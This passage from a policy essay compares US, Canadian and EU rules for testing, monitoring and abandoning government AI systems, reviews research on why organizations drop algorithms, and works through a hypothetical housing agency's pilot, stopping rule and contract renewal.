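The testing rules provide for independent evaluation, which directly addresses the problem of buyers who all rely on the same demonstration. The agency must use data it has defined itself. The data should be as similar as possible to the data in actual use, and the vendor should not have access to it. An agency may let the vendor run the tests instead, but must then monitor them closely and get enough detail to reproduce the results if practicable.

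The rules are weakest on deciding when to stop using an AI system. An agency must make sure it could afford to stop, but it only "should" decide beforehand what would lead it to do so. If it doesn't, the staff who run the system can explain away each disappointing result as it arrives.

Portability is also limited because an agency can take its records to a new supplier but usually cannot take a proprietary model. The Pentagon's testers also found that different models needed different prompts. The rules also don't cover ordinary commercial products that contain some AI, such as a word processor. A vendor could therefore add an important AI feature to software an agency already uses, much as many hospitals received a sepsis model inside their records system. OMB suggests that agencies consider requiring notice of new features, but doesn't oblige them to.

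The memorandum also encourages agencies to favour vendors whose prices don't push them to concentrate spending on one company, and cites exclusive discounts as something to avoid. But four months later, the government's central buyer began offering chatbots for a dollar. Those offers came from several competing vendors, which reduces the danger of lock-in.

The memorandum also required a shared online repository to help agencies buy AI. OMB suggests that it include contract wording, negotiated prices and other tools. Only federal agencies can use the repository, and it would be more useful if it were open to states and cities and included reports of failed pilots. OMB added requirements on the political neutrality of language models in December 2025. M-25-22 was apparently still current in May 2026, when OECD's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2026)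 entered it in an international register of AI policies.

### Canada's directive

Canada's federal rules are older and focus on decisions about people. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023 version) requires a department to complete and publish an impact assessment before using a system. The assessment assigns one of four levels, ranging from brief, reversible effects to irreversible ones. At level one, the system may decide alone and needs no outside review. At levels three and four, a person must make the final decision. The department's head must approve a level-three system. The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a level-four system, which also needs a published review by at least two experts.

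According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers even a system that only gives an officer a summary or a score. It also covers pilots that affect real applicants, so a department can't avoid it by calling a system an experiment. A department has to reassess a system after a significant change, such as using it on a different group of people. Routine retraining that doesn't significantly affect how the system works is exempt, but someone has to judge which kind of change an update is.

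The directive applies to about 97 institutions but excludes some large ones, including the Canada Revenue Agency, which makes many decisions about individuals. Researchers could use this gap to compare how often the agency and a department under the directive change or drop their systems.

The 2023 version also required departments to plan for what they would do if the more serious systems became unavailable. Of these rules, this one comes closest to requiring that an office be able to work without AI, although a plan to restore the system quickly might satisfy it. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft, left that requirement out of its section on quality. It proposed instead that departments record complaints and cases where staff overrode the system, and use these records to correct problems. Before launch, departments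 would also have to send the Treasury Board Secretariat a summary of how the system complied.

The government updated the directive in June 2025, as IAB Canada's *Policy Summer Reading List* reported. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI risk in Canada, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply.

### The EU's duties on users of AI

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on deployers, meaning organizations that use an AI system in their work. A deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, give trained people the authority to oversee the system, and monitor it. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a serious risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. This duty to suspend use makes the Act stronger than M-25-22 in one respect. Public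 bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. A week before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them, on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Kind of high-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, education or policing | 2 December 2027 |
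| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that were already on the market or in use | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems already on the market when the duties begin remain exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type of system, so an old, unchanged hiring tool could still be exempt when a company buys it in 2029. This gives vendors a reason to release products before the deadline and to avoid changing them much afterwards, even in ways that would make them safer. The effect may not last long for AI, since vendors who stop updating their models will soon lose customers. But the exemption works against the aim of learning about a system before many people depend on it.

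The EU also weakened the duty to train staff. Deployers previously had to ensure sufficient AI literacy, but now they only have to take measures to support it. The law firm White & Case advises companies in its summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), that the postponement gives them more time but does not much reduce the work, and that most transparency duties have applied since August 2026. The European Disability Forum, quoted in EPR's *European Parliament adopts AI Act Simplification Position*, objects that the amendments weaken protections for fundamental rights. Both can be right, because the postponed duties remain in law but protect nobody until they apply.

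### How organizations abandon established systems

Deinstitutionalization is sociologists' term for the weakening and abandonment of a taken-for-granted practice. Christine Oliver (1992) argued that its causes are political, functional and social. Political causes include a performance crisis that discredits the practice's supporters and the arrival of people with different interests. Functional causes make the practice seem less useful, for example when an organization clarifies its goals and sees that the practice doesn't serve them. Social causes, such as a merger, high staff turnover or a new law, break up the shared understanding that made the practice seem natural. Oliver also thought that inertia could keep a practice going despite these pressures. The paper is theoretical, so it identifies possible causes but doesn't show which matters most.

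Joanna Redden and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab examined 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled (*Automating Public Services*, 2022). The most common factor, present in about half the cases, was the agency's own doubt about whether the system worked. Other factors included protests and criticism from civil society, press investigations, lawsuits and political intervention, and many systems faced several of these at once.

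Nari Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 cases in which organizations abandoned an algorithm because of harm it had caused or might cause. They describe a process in which people discover a problem, diagnose it, publicize it and argue with the organization, which then decides to abandon the system and shuts it down. The steps can repeat. Opacity obstructs this process most at the beginning, because people can't campaign against a system they don't know about.

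Both studies include only systems that organizations stopped using or developing, so they provide limited evidence about what causes cancellation. If half of all cancelled systems had faced critical press coverage, but so had half of those that survived, the coverage might have made no difference. A better study would start with a list of systems in use, such as a government's inventory, and follow them all for several years.

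In some cases, an organization has dropped a system because it didn't work. In 2017 the child-welfare agency in Illinois dropped a program that had rated more than 4,000 children as having at least a 90% chance of death or serious injury, but had failed to flag some children who later died. Other organizations have stopped only under outside pressure. In 2020 Britain's Home Office stopped using a tool that sorted visa applications partly by nationality, after campaigners had taken the department to court.

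More recent cases suggest that timing matters a great deal. In June 2025 MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* reported that Amsterdam had tried to build a fair system for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city corrected a bias it had found in development, then ran a live pilot in 2023. A different bias appeared, and the system did no better than caseworkers, so the city ended the project after spending about half a million euros. In January 2025 the *Guardian* reported that Britain's welfare department had dropped at least six AI prototypes, partly because they were hard to make reliable enough for wide use. Neither organization had yet arranged its work around the systems, which must have made them much easier to drop.

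Businesses have reversed decisions to replace staff with AI. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia apologized for cutting 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice system, and offered to keep the staff, whose union said call volumes had been rising. The reversal came within about a month, before the people who knew the work had left. The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026 shows that a political decision can displace even an established system, though other AI models replaced it.

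### What delay costs

Delaying adoption is harmful when the tool works. In the Swedish mammography trial, screening with AI support found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. If that held elsewhere, a programme that screened a million women a year would find about 1,400 fewer cancers for each year it delayed adoption. The true benefit may be smaller, but a delay of several years could still lead to more deaths.

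How long an organization should delay adoption depends on how easily it could reverse the decision. Suppose a system has a 70% chance of saving an agency $1 million a year and a 30% chance of losing it $1 million a year. If the agency adopts the system now and never learns whether it saves money, it can expect to gain $400,000 a year. If it first spends a year on a conclusive trial, it gains nothing that year but can expect $700,000 a year afterwards, so waiting pays off about 16 months after the trial ends. But if the agency could learn just as much from a year of ordinary use, and then remove the system at no cost, it would do better to start at once. Reversible adoption can therefore replace some delay, as long as the agency measures the results and early errors don't do lasting harm.

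A company that waits alone may also fall behind rivals that learn to use AI while it is still testing. Wang's research gives this some support, because companies that invested in fashionable technology did worse at first but better by the third year. Small trials would let a company learn without committing itself, and rules that apply to everyone would remove much of the disadvantage of waiting. The argument is weaker for most public agencies, which have no rivals to lose customers to, but it has some force for armies and for agencies that defend computer networks.

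Xavier also raises an objection from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that governments acting early may entrench weak or badly designed rules. In response, Xavier proposes setting conditions in advance, so that certain incidents or capabilities automatically trigger an independent review or suspension, and reviewing the arrangements every three or six months. This seems sensible, but Xavier has not tested the proposed framework.

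Small organizations can't do much of this alone. Most town councils can't afford a $300,000 trial, but 30 councils could share one for $10,000 each. Each council would still need a local check, because the same system can perform very differently in different places, as the hospitals using Epic's sepsis models found. A few hundred cases may be enough to catch a gross failure. Sharing also carries a risk, because a flaw in the common trial would mislead all 30 councils.

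### One agency's decision

A hypothetical housing agency decides 20,000 applications a year. It takes 40 days on average, and 6% of its decisions are wrong. A vendor offers an AI system that summarizes each application and recommends a decision. Before looking at any results, the agency publishes its goal of deciding within 30 days without making appreciably more errors.

The agency first tests the system on 1,000 old applications that the vendor has never seen and for which experienced officers have agreed on the right answer. If more than 10% of the system's recommendations are wrong, the agency will go no further. This test is cheap, affects nobody and rules out the worst products, but it can't show how officers will behave when given a recommendation.

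The system passes, so the agency runs a six-month pilot. It randomly assigns 2,000 applications to officers who use the system and 2,000 to officers who don't. Two other officers then check every decision without knowing which group it came from. At 15 minutes per check, this takes 2,000 hours, or more than a year's work for one person.

The agency has set its stopping rule in advance. It will abandon the system unless the pilot shows, with 95% confidence, that the error rate with AI is at most two percentage points higher than without it. It will also pause the pilot at once if an officer using the system misses an emergency that the system marked as routine.

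The error rate in the pilot is 5.5% with AI (110 errors) and 6% without it (120 errors). The difference is uncertain by about 1.4 points either way, so the true rate with AI could be up to about 0.9 points higher, which is within the two-point limit. Decisions now take 28 days. The limit would allow 400 more wrong decisions a year, which may seem generous, but halving it would require a pilot of about 16,000 applications, most of a year's work, to keep the same chance of passing a system as accurate as the staff.

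The agency signs a two-year contract that ends automatically. Every quarter it checks 400 randomly chosen decisions, and it will suspend the system if 35 or more are wrong. If the error rate stays at 5.5%, the chance of a false alarm during the whole contract is about 4%. If the rate rises to 10%, each check has about an 82% chance of detecting the increase. Officers also spend one day a month working without the system.

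In the fifth quarter, after the vendor updates its model, the check finds 41 errors. The agency suspends the system for three weeks while the vendor restores the old version, and officers handle applications without it. Decisions take longer, but nobody has to relearn the job. The next check finds 23 errors.

The agency treats renewal as a separate decision and gives it to a manager who had no part in the purchase. The system saves staff time worth $280,000 a year, but the checks and practice days cost $60,000, so the agency breaks even at a price of $220,000. The original price was $120,000, but the vendor now wants $250,000, which would leave the agency $30,000 worse off. The manager might still pay that if applicants benefit enough from getting an answer 12 days sooner. A rival offers a similar system for $170,000, and it does equally well on the 1,000 old applications that the agency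 has kept secret for this purpose. The manager tells the first vendor that the agency will end the contract unless the price falls below $220,000, and books a pilot of the rival's system in case it doesn't.
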